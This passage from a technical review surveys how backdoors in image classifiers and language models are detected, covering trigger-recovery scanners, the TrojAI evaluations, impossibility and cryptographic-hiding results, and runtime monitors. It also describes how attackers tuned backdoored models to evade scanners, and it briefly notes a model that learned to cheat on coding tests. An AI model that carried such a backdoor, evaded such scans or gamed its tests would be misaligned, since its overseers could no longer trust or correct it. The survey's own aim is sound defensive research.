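The look-ahead in step 3 makes up for the small number of prompts. In the kidnapping example, the average probabilities after "We" were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing the more likely word led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a harmless Q-score of 0.37. But the most likely next word after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the attacker's sentence.

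In the main test, on 122 open language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. It missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. It also ranked a set of 20 larger models correctly. BAIT uses only output probabilities, so it doesn't need the weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three closed OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT detected all three, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

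BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a largely fixed response. When Shen and colleagues planted backdoors with responses that varied in wording, BAIT missed two of four models. Those two backdoors worked only about half the time, but that could be often enough to cause harm in a control room. An attacker who trained a model to evade BAIT also lowered its score to 0.89, just below the detection threshold. That model's answers to ordinary prompts scored about a third lower for quality, and it gave the attacker's response to 9% of prompts without the trigger, so a buyer would probably have noticed a problem in ordinary testing.

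### Microsoft's scanner: recovering the trigger from memory

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers returned to searching for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model instead of trying every possible token sequence. Microsoft describes three signatures of a backdoored model that the scanner relies on.

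One sign of a backdoor is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens interact mainly with one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them little weight, so a chart of the attention values shows two separate triangles. The trigger also makes the output far more predictable. A request for a poem normally has many possible answers, but with the trigger present the model may give the same fixed reply to any request.

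Another signature is memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in Microsoft's tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

The remaining signature is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that parts or altered versions of a trigger can also work. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that, in separate experiments, words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful behaviour. The scanner therefore doesn't need to recover the exact trigger.

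It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it write freely, using 510 different settings for how it picks each token.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and keeps the largest group of related strings.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each one. A candidate scores well if the rest of the prompt gives it little attention, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The ten best candidates go on to the last step.
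4. It adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as asking for the capital of France. If answers that should differ become nearly identical, it reports a backdoor.

For models that write insecure code when triggered, the scanner's last step is instead to report a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response (88%) and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In three of the five fixed-response models it missed, the best candidate was a piece of the attacker's response rather than the trigger. In the other two, step 2 failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text.

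The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which Microsoft describes as a low false positive rate. Thirteen models are too few to establish that, because a detector that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One of the clean models also came close to the threshold.

These tests also used heavy poisoning. For the fixed-response backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether models poisoned as lightly as those of Souly and colleagues would leak their triggers, so the 88% detection rate may not apply to such models.

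Microsoft says the scanner needs the model files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model, and nobody has yet tested it on models that also process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a trigger may depend on context instead of fixed words, and that an attacker could make a backdoor less fuzzy. For safety-critical uses, the restriction to text is the most important of these limits because it excludes models that combine a camera image with written instructions.

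Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models and found a lower detection rate than its developers had. BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families, while their own scanner detected between 67% and 100% of the same models. They were comparing BAIT with their own method on their own models, but BAIT's original test has the same weakness, because Shen and colleagues made most of the models in it. A buyer should expect either scanner to do worse on models made by someone else.

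### Comparing a model with a clean imitation

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't assume a fixed response or memorised data. The examiner trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts that activate the backdoor.

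The imitation has to match the suspect model's internal activations as well as its answers. The examiner runs about 10,000 prompts from real conversations through both models and adjusts the trusted one until its activations in each layer are as close as possible to the suspect's. The examiner then scores a new prompt *x* by the difference that remains:

*s(x)* = Σ (1 − cos(*h*ᵣ, *h*ₛ))

The sum runs over the layers, and *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ are the activations of the imitation and the suspect. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect match adds nothing to the score.

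An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can look at which topics score highest. One of the test models replied with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, at 6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 standard deviations above that average. Neither group contained the actual trigger, but an examiner could work out from the two together where to look.

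On all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Haselhorst and colleagues also measured how well each ranking placed the relevant groups near the top, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. These figures may overstate the method's performance, because the 518 groups included a few that the researchers had deliberately placed close to the triggers. They argue that any large set of prompts would contain similar groups.

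The lowest figure, 0.40, was for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. An arbitrary string like this has no related topics, so an examiner can't get closer to it by trying similar prompts. Microsoft's scanner recovered this trigger in most of its tests, which suggests that the two methods suit different backdoors.

Attackers who know about activation matching can weaken the signal. In a test on the Harry Potter model, one attempt moved the most relevant group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. A milder attempt moved the group to 31st place, and the backdoor worked on 48%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the backdoor damages it. This is only partly reassuring for a safety-critical system, because a trigger that works about half the time is still dangerous and an examiner might not read as far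 as the 31st group.

The method has been tested less than BAIT. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the main results include no false positive rate for clean models. Some group always ranks first, so a person has to judge whether it points to a backdoor or to a harmless difference, such as two developers training their models to refuse different requests. A high score doesn't prove an attack, because the method also picked out a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, which is a defect but not strictly a backdoor.

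### What a model may not have memorised

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether a model leaks the kind of backdoor they studied. They let one of their own models, which had a broad semantic trigger, write 512 texts freely, and only one text related to the backdoor. By contrast, in Microsoft's tests with a fixed response, the original trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family.

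A scanner that looks for recurring strings can do little with a single text among 512. Even if the model had leaked more, the scanner might not have found the trigger, because a trigger that consists of a meaning has no fixed wording. Users can express obsession with Harry Potter in many ways, and their messages might share only the name. The name alone wouldn't necessarily activate the backdoor, since Haselhorst and colleagues trained the model to ignore mere mentions of the topic.

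The result comes from one model and doesn't isolate the cause. About 5% of that model's training examples carried the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's fixed-response tests, so lighter poisoning may explain part of the difference. Either way, if a scanner that relies on memorisation finds nothing, that is weak evidence against backdoors with semantic triggers or light poisoning.

The two approaches can be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by activation matching, the one related to the backdoor came second. An examiner could let a suspect model write freely, rank the texts this way and read the top few, instead of discarding everything that doesn't recur.

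Searching for a trigger can fail even when the examiner already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct semantic triggers from the internals of a language model using this knowledge. Their starting point resembles that of a safety engineer who begins with a hazard. Their methods recovered triggers from simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

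### Computing cost and assumptions

The time needed to look for a trigger depends on how many possibilities have to be tried. Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class or for each pair of classes. If each search took a minute, a classifier with 43 classes would take 43 minutes to check by class, but checking all 1,806 pairs would take about 30 hours.

BAIT takes longer to scan models with larger vocabularies. In the main test, a scan took an average of 13 minutes. For models of similar size trained on the same data, it took about 5 minutes with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes with 256,000. Among larger models, the longest average scan time was about 95 minutes. Small models can also be slow to scan. In Microsoft's comparison, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a model with 270 million parameters.

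Microsoft's scanner runs the model without training it, which reduces the computation needed. Activation matching requires a short training run for every suspect model, and larger models need more computation. A carmaker that releases a few updates a year can run a day of computing for each, but a public platform that receives many new models every day would have to reserve the slower methods for suspicious ones.

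| Method | What the examiner needs | What the search assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean images | A small, fixed patch; most classes unaffected |
| ODSCAN | Weights and training data | A solid-colour patch that turns one class into another |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and 20 clean prompts | A largely fixed response |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Memorised poisoned text that contains the trigger |
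| Activation matching | Weights, a trusted model and ordinary prompts | Test prompts close in meaning to the trigger |

The examiner should compare these assumptions with the threat model before running a scan. If the threat model for a stop-sign detector includes a sticker with a printed pattern, a search limited to solid colours doesn't cover it, however long the program runs. The safety case should record the sizes, shapes and types of trigger that the search allowed, and the number of classes or pairs it tried.

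## How much a clean offline scan proves

A scan that finds nothing makes a backdoor less likely, but how much less depends on how often the scan misses one. Developers usually measure that rate on models they made themselves. TrojAI offers better evidence, because one group planted the backdoors and others had to find them.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020. The programme was based on a scenario in which a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and must decide whether to trust it. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators produced 19,264 trained models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

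Each round of the programme covered one kind of task. The first rounds used classifiers for synthetic traffic signs, and later ones covered text, object detection, agents that act in simulated worlds, and security software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the tests, normally divided a round's models into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors and kept the test and holdout sets secret.

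Each team uploaded its detector as a single file. NIST ran the file on the hidden test models, inside a virtual machine with no network connection, and returned the score. Teams therefore couldn't find backdoors by studying the hidden models by hand, which would have shown nothing about automatic scanning. They could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually have tuned their detectors to the test set, so NIST used the holdout set to check for that.

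NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. A detector gave each model a probability of being backdoored, and its score was −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Lower scores were better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.69. Answering 90% for a clean model gives 2.3, and answering 100% gives an infinite score, so teams learned to cap their answers. They spent so much time adjusting probabilities that the programme switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

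A detector can rank models well without giving usable probabilities. In one image round, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than if it had given every model a 50% chance of being backdoored. The cross-entropy was so high because the detector was too often confident and wrong.

ROC-AUC also doesn't determine a detector's error rates. Suppose two detectors both score 0.96. The first ranks 4% of the backdoored models below every clean one and the rest above, so it can catch 96% of backdoors without a false alarm. The second ranks 4% of the clean models above every backdoored one and the rest below, so it can't catch any backdoors without also flagging those clean models. A safety case therefore has to include the true and false positive rates at the threshold the developer used.

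### The spread of scores

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that trigger inversion reached in ten of the rounds.

| Task | Round | Hidden test models | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of reviews | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
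| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Control of a simulated agent | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Android app analysis | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic detection | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds are the closest to what a car's camera system does, and their scores are high. The network-traffic round used models that recognise traffic from hijacked computers. Its score of 0.71 means that when a clean model was paired with a backdoored one, the clean model looked more suspicious in 29% of pairs. An operator scanning a model that guards a plant's network therefore can't rely on the object-detection scores.

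The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models. If six of them were backdoored, a detector that catches 61% of such backdoors would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

The table also shows trigger inversion at its best. In the image round of February 2021, the three teams that used trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Reese and colleagues list scores for 17 of the programme's 25 detection rounds, and the other eight may have suited the approach less well.

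### Detectors tuned to one round

The evaluators exchanged models between three image-classification rounds to test whether detectors worked beyond the round they were built for. Reese and colleagues report that one team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and by the last round some also did well on models from the first round and reasonably well on those from the second.

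Within a round, some detectors were also tuned too closely to the published models. One team's early submissions scored very well on those models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones. Test and holdout scores stayed close, so the teams apparently had not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

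Many detectors still worked with a different architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the number of passes through the data. A carmaker that changed these settings between releases would have to measure the scan's error rates again on models trained the new way, even if the architecture stayed the same.

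Combining detectors did not reliably beat using a single one. For the first nine rounds, the evaluators fitted two kinds of formula that merged the best detectors' scores into one. The better formula beat every individual detector on the test models in all nine rounds, but on the holdout models in only five. Holdout is the fairer comparison because the evaluators had picked the detectors for their test results. In the question-answering round of September 2021, one formula's cross-entropy rose from 0.33 on the test models to 0.70 on the holdout models, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

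One likely reason is that the detectors made similar mistakes. Within each round, the average correlation between two detectors' scores was between 0.68 and 0.87, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly. In a separate experiment, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. A buyer who can run two scans should therefore choose methods that work on different principles.

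### Clean models that look backdoored

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Some detectors flagged models that were badly trained rather than backdoored, because a model that often mistakes one class for another can look as if it was deliberately trained to do so. NIST therefore used only accurate models (above 99% in the early image rounds) and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples. Commercial models don't have to meet these standards, so a buyer will probably get more false alarms than the TrojAI teams did.

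Other false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural backdoors, which are false shortcuts that clean models learn from their data. A trigger-inversion program also finds these because it searches for any small pattern that changes the output. The evaluators used statistical methods and patch attacks to identify such weaknesses, but telling them apart from planted backdoors remains an open problem.

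The model needs repair whether the backdoor is natural or planted. The distinction matters when the carmaker decides whether to trust the supplier's other models or whether to search its own company for an intruder.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's test sets contained mainly backdoors that worked reliably. In the language-model round, every trigger had to have an attack success rate above 95%. But an attacker who can present the trigger repeatedly may only need it to work one time in five, and a weaker backdoor takes fewer poisoned examples to create.

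The evaluators tested this with models that had failed the entry requirements. In a question-answering round, the weak backdoors in these models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a 0-to-1 measure of success, whereas the official ones had to exceed 0.75. Detection performance fell only slightly, with half of the submitted detectors losing less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC.

Language-model detectors were much less consistent. Four teams had perfect scores in the official round, but when the evaluators ran these teams' detectors on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise figure, but they show that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't carry over to weaker ones, which here could include triggers that still work most of the time.

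### From error rates to a probability

After a scan, the probability that a buyer's model has a backdoor depends on the result, the scan's error rates, and how common backdoors are among similar models.

Suppose 1% of models are backdoored, and a scan catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models:

- 100 are backdoored. The scan flags 90 and passes 10.
- 9,900 are clean. The scan flags 495 and passes 9,405.

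The scan flags 585 models, 90 of which are backdoored, so a flagged model has about a 15% chance of being backdoored. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 are backdoored, or about 0.1%.

Most flagged models are therefore clean, even though the scan sounds accurate. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would discard more than five clean models for each backdoored one, so the sensible response to a flag is a slower examination.

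A clean result has the same effect whatever the starting share. It multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the scan's miss rate divided by the share of clean models that pass:

odds after = odds before × 0.10 / 0.95

This cuts the odds to roughly a ninth or a tenth of what they were. The final answer still depends heavily on the starting share.

| Backdoored before the scan | Probability if flagged | Probability if passed |
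|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

Nobody knows the true share, so the buyer has to estimate it from the model's origin. A model that a carmaker trained itself on controlled data might belong in the first row. An anonymous download could belong in the last row, and even after a clean scan it would be more suspect than the carmaker's model was before being scanned.

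A second scan with the same error rates would lower the 0.1% to about 0.01%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first scan's.

All these figures assume that the scan catches 90% of real backdoors, but the developer measured that rate only on the attacks in a test. Suppose the scan cannot recognise half of all real backdoors and flags them only as often as it flags clean models, 5% of the time. The overall detection rate is then 47.5%, and a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of containing a backdoor, more than five times the earlier figure.

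Even that calculation assumes attackers choose their methods at random. Attackers who knew how DFBScanner worked cut its detection rate to 12% on one set of image classifiers. At that detection rate, with 5% false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.9%. The 0.1% estimate is therefore fair only for attacks like those in the test, by attackers who haven't adapted to the scan.

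### Why no scan can catch every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues proved that, for image data, no scan can catch every kind of backdoor, including ones made to evade it, so a better scan could not remove this condition.

In this setting, a developer trains a model on *N* examples, some of which an attacker may have replaced with triggered examples. A detector must determine whether this happened. Half of the cases are backdoored, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The detector must keep its error rate at or below a limit *α* for every kind of clean data and every attack.

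The proof assumes a detector with more information than any real examiner has. It has the entire training set, the model, and the exact probability of every clean example. If detection fails with all this information, it also fails for an examiner who has only the finished model and some clean images.

The theorem also requires clean and triggered data to be very different. The measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Pichler and colleagues require a distance of at least 1 − *β*, where *β* is small. If |*X*| is the number of different examples that could exist, a detector with error rate *α* is possible only if

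*N* ≥ ½ ln(2*α*) + √(¼ (ln 2*α*)² + (*β*|*X*| − 1) × ln(1/(2*α*)))

When |*X*| is large, the right-hand side is close to the square root of *β*|*X*| × ln(1/(2*α*)). If there are infinitely many possible examples, no finite training set is large enough, and every detector does no better than guessing against some combination of data and attack.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for a good chance that two share a birthday among 365 days. Suppose clean examples are drawn evenly from a huge collection, and the attacker's from a secret, randomly chosen 0.1% of it. The two distributions differ greatly, yet each of the attacker's examples looks like a clean one. Only repeated examples can reveal the attack, because draws from a smaller collection repeat sooner. Repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square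 root of the smaller collection's size.

The next table applies the bound to real datasets, with an error rate of 10% and *β* = 0.001.

| Data | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 60 |
| Heart-disease records | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | 10⁹ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| LISA (traffic signs) | 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no dataset will ever come near the size required for photographs. A universal backdoor detector for a car's camera model is therefore impossible in this sense. The same result applies to input-level detection, so online monitoring can't be universal either.

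For very simple data, the same work proves the opposite. A detector with error rate *α* exists whenever

*α* > 2|*X*| × exp(−2*Nγ*²(1 − *β*)² / |*X*|²)

where *γ* is the poisoned share of the training data. Take a control-room model whose only input is a switch with ten positions, and count each position with its label as one example, so that |*X*| is 10. If an attacker poisons 10% of the data, about 27,000 training records are enough for an error rate of 10%, with *β* again at 0.001. This detector, too, needs the training set and exact knowledge of the clean data.

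The impossibility theorem is about the worst case. It covers every possible arrangement of pixels, including pure noise, and attacks that nobody could carry out with a sticker. Real photographs occupy a tiny, highly structured part of that space. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a yellow square on a stop sign is hard to find, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. They conclude that every working detector depends on assumptions about the attack or the data, whether or not its developer has stated them.

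### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Pichler and colleagues show that for every detector, there must be some attack it cannot detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that evade all practical detectors at once. The attacker is a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to alter any input slightly and obtain the output it wants, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

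They prove two versions, which differ in what the customer can inspect.

The first type of backdoor works for any model but assumes that the customer can only send it inputs and read the outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The customer can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as does any customer who verifies signed model files. It doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the weights.

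The second version remains hidden even from a customer who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The guarantee covers two simple kinds of model, and for each it depends on an assumption that most experts believe but nobody has proved. For models that use a method called random Fourier features, the assumption is that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For networks with a single hidden layer, it is that finding certain hidden patterns in random data is hard.

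Neither kind of model resembles the deep networks in a modern car, but later work has narrowed the gap. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee that even a customer with full access cannot detect the backdoor. It now covers a wider class of networks, as well as language models. The method depends on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading it reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes. This limits its practical reach, because the guarantee requires honest models to contain obfuscated parts too. A buyer who found such a part in an ordinary network would have good reason to ask why it was there.

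*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoored deep networks that no algorithm can distinguish from clean ones, however long it runs. This removes the reliance on limited computing power, so faster computers or a break in today's cryptography would not make these backdoors detectable.

None of these papers reports an attack on a working system, and all assume an attacker with far more control than someone who slips pictures into a dataset. They matter for a safety case because they show that a clean scan can't rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled and dishonest supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk.

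### What specified attacks leave open to a defender

The impossibility results do not rule out the more modest claim that a scan finds backdoors of a specified kind, planted in a specified way. TrojAI's better scores are evidence for such claims. One recent theorem also shows that limiting how an attacker can plant a backdoor can remove the cryptographic obstacle entirely.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. For such an attack to work, the training process must be able to learn from examples the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training process and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model, so the attacker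 couldn't plant it.

A defender who repeats the training can expect a copy of the backdoor with the same error rates. For example, if the original fails to fire on 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of the others, the copy should do the same.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with the easier rule, but both stayed at chance with the cryptographically hard one.

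This result is less useful before deployment than it sounds. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an examiner of a new model doesn't have. Such examples might come from an investigation after an incident, or from testers who happened to find the trigger. The theorem is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

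The possibility of a cryptographically hidden backdoor gives a developer a reason to keep control of training. Suppose a carmaker buys images from outside but trains the model from scratch on its own computers, with its own code and random numbers. If an attacker can then tamper only with the images' labels, they can't plant such a backdoor. If the carmaker rents the training from another company, it can supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this option and note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only when the supplier is hired for its computing power, because a supplier hired for its expertise chooses the procedure, which leaves no agreed procedure to check against.

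### Guarantees for small triggers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no trigger up to a stated size can change the output, and does not try to find the backdoor. The proof holds for every trigger within that limit, including ones designed by someone who knows the defence, whereas an average detection rate can hide an attack that always succeeds.

The usual technique is randomised smoothing. Some versions add noise during training. Others, like the one that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, leave the model alone and add noise when it is used:

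1. The system makes many copies of the input and adds different random noise to each.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It outputs the label that most copies received.

A small trigger moves the image only slightly, so the noisy copies of the triggered image have nearly the same distribution as those of the clean one, and the vote can't change much. This is true of any model, backdoored or not, so the buyer can rely on the guarantee without trusting the supplier. However, the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the model misreads the clean sign, the certified label is wrong.

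For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the label is safe against any change up to the size

*r* = *σ* × *z*(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and *z*(*p*) is how many standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve a point must be for a share *p* of the area under the curve to lie below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

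If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), *σ* is 0.25 and the model labels 90% of the copies "stop", then *z* is 1.28 and the guarantee covers changes of size up to 0.32. A sticker that covers 10 × 10 pixels in three colours changes 300 values. If it changes each by 0.5, the size of the change is √(300 × 0.25), or about 8.7, which is 27 times the limit. For the guarantee to include the sticker with the same 90% vote, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 6.8, nearly seven times the whole range from black to white, which would completely obscure the stop sign.

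An invisible trigger may also be too large. Changing every pixel of a 512 × 512 greyscale medical scan by one step out of 255 gives a size of about 2.0, which is six times the limit. This is why Pichler and colleagues describe the existing guarantees as restricted to very small triggers and argue that no certificate can hold in general against a capable attacker.

Smoothing has two other drawbacks. The noise lowers accuracy on clean images, and lowers it further when the guarantee must cover larger triggers. The model also has to run many times on each input. With 1,000 noisy copies per frame, a car whose camera delivers 30 frames a second would need 30,000 runs a second, probably more than its computer can manage for a large network. This is less of a problem for a hospital that can wait a minute for a result.

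The developer also has to choose the amount of noise without knowing the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns this amount in advance can prepare a trigger large enough to still work despite the noise.

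## Online monitoring for triggered inputs

An online monitor, unlike an offline examiner, receives the trigger whenever an attacker uses the backdoor. It can alter the triggered input and run the model again, or record the model's internal activity while the model processes the input.

An online monitor has little time, and nobody labels inputs as they arrive, so it can't check whether an output is correct. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, explain that it has to measure a surrogate instead, a quantity that tends to change when the model fails. Every monitor also takes computing power from the main task, so they recommend monitoring only the sources of data through which a threat can reach the model. Their example is a system that diagnoses heart disease from heart traces, ultrasound images and patient records. If an attacker could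 put a trigger in any of these, a monitor that checked only the images would miss triggers in the other two.

### Disturbing the input

A trigger that works on any image has to determine the model's output regardless of what else the image shows. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect triggered inputs by laying another picture over the input and checking the model's confidence. Confidence usually drops for a clean stop sign, but a stop sign carrying the trigger usually still gets the attacker's label with high confidence.

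STRIP works in five steps:

1. It makes *N* copies of the incoming image.
2. It blends each copy with a different clean image from a stored set.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of each class.
4. It calculates the average entropy of these probabilities.
5. It raises an alarm if the average is at or below a threshold.

With *yₙᵢ* as the probability that the model gives to class *i* on copy *n*, the average entropy is

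*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *yₙᵢ* log₂ *yₙᵢ*

A copy contributes an entropy of 1 if the model is evenly split between two classes, and 0.08 if it assigns 99% probability to one class and 1% to another. The formula measures how uncertain the model is on each copy. It doesn't measure whether all the copies receive the same label, although the method is often described as doing so.

The operator can set the threshold without any triggered images. For a classifier of German traffic signs, clean images had an average entropy of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Gao and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and set the threshold at 0.081, so that about 1% of clean images should fall below it and be wrongly flagged. STRIP then missed none of 2,000 triggered signs, so by the rule of three its miss rate on that trigger is probably below 0.15%. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger,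 it missed 1.85% at the same false positive rate, compared with the overall figure of under 1% in the paper's abstract.

Most of the tests used 100 copies, but 10 were enough for the traffic signs. Running these 10 copies added 6.1 milliseconds to the normal 4.6, which would fit into the 33 milliseconds between camera frames. But the images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and the network had only about 277,000 weights. A carmaker whose detector already uses most of the 33 milliseconds could not run it ten more times on every frame without extra hardware.

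STRIP is unreliable against a trigger that works only on certain classes, because blending in other images can then weaken the backdoor too. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that worked on seven of ten classes. Triggered and clean images still had different entropies on the whole, but the researchers concluded that an operator with no triggered examples could not rely on STRIP. The basic search in Neural Cleanse has the same weakness. Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP works well against large triggers, and it separated clean images from ones with a semi-transparent cartoon laid over the whole picture.

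Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, disturb the image by brightening it. Their method multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at full brightness, and counts how many of the five copies keep the original label:

*S(x)* = (number of copies with *f(n × x)* = *f(x)*) / 5

The score is the share of brightened copies of an image that keep its original label, so if four of five copies keep it, the score is 0.8. Clean images tend to lose their label as they wash out, while triggered ones tend to keep it. The method uses only the model's predicted labels, so a hospital could apply it to a model on a supplier's server. If the hospital also has some clean images of each class (Guo and colleagues used 100 per class), it can adjust the score for classes whose clean images keep their label unusually often.

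The table compares the ROC-AUC of the two methods on CIFAR-10, with this adjustment for SCALE-UP.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Patch that varies in position and appearance | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Different pattern for each image | 0.50 | 0.95 |

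STRIP did no better than guessing on the last two triggers. SCALE-UP separated images with those triggers from clean ones well, and added only about 5% to the running time when the computer processed all the copies together. But without the class adjustment, five copies allow only six scores. The strictest useful threshold flags every image whose five copies all keep its label. If 1% of clean images meet that condition, the operator can't get the false alarm rate below 1% without making more copies.

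An attacker who trained the model to evade SCALE-UP reduced the detector's ROC-AUC to 0.47, but slight random noise then disabled the backdoor on many images. Guo and colleagues suggest that defenders could add such noise.

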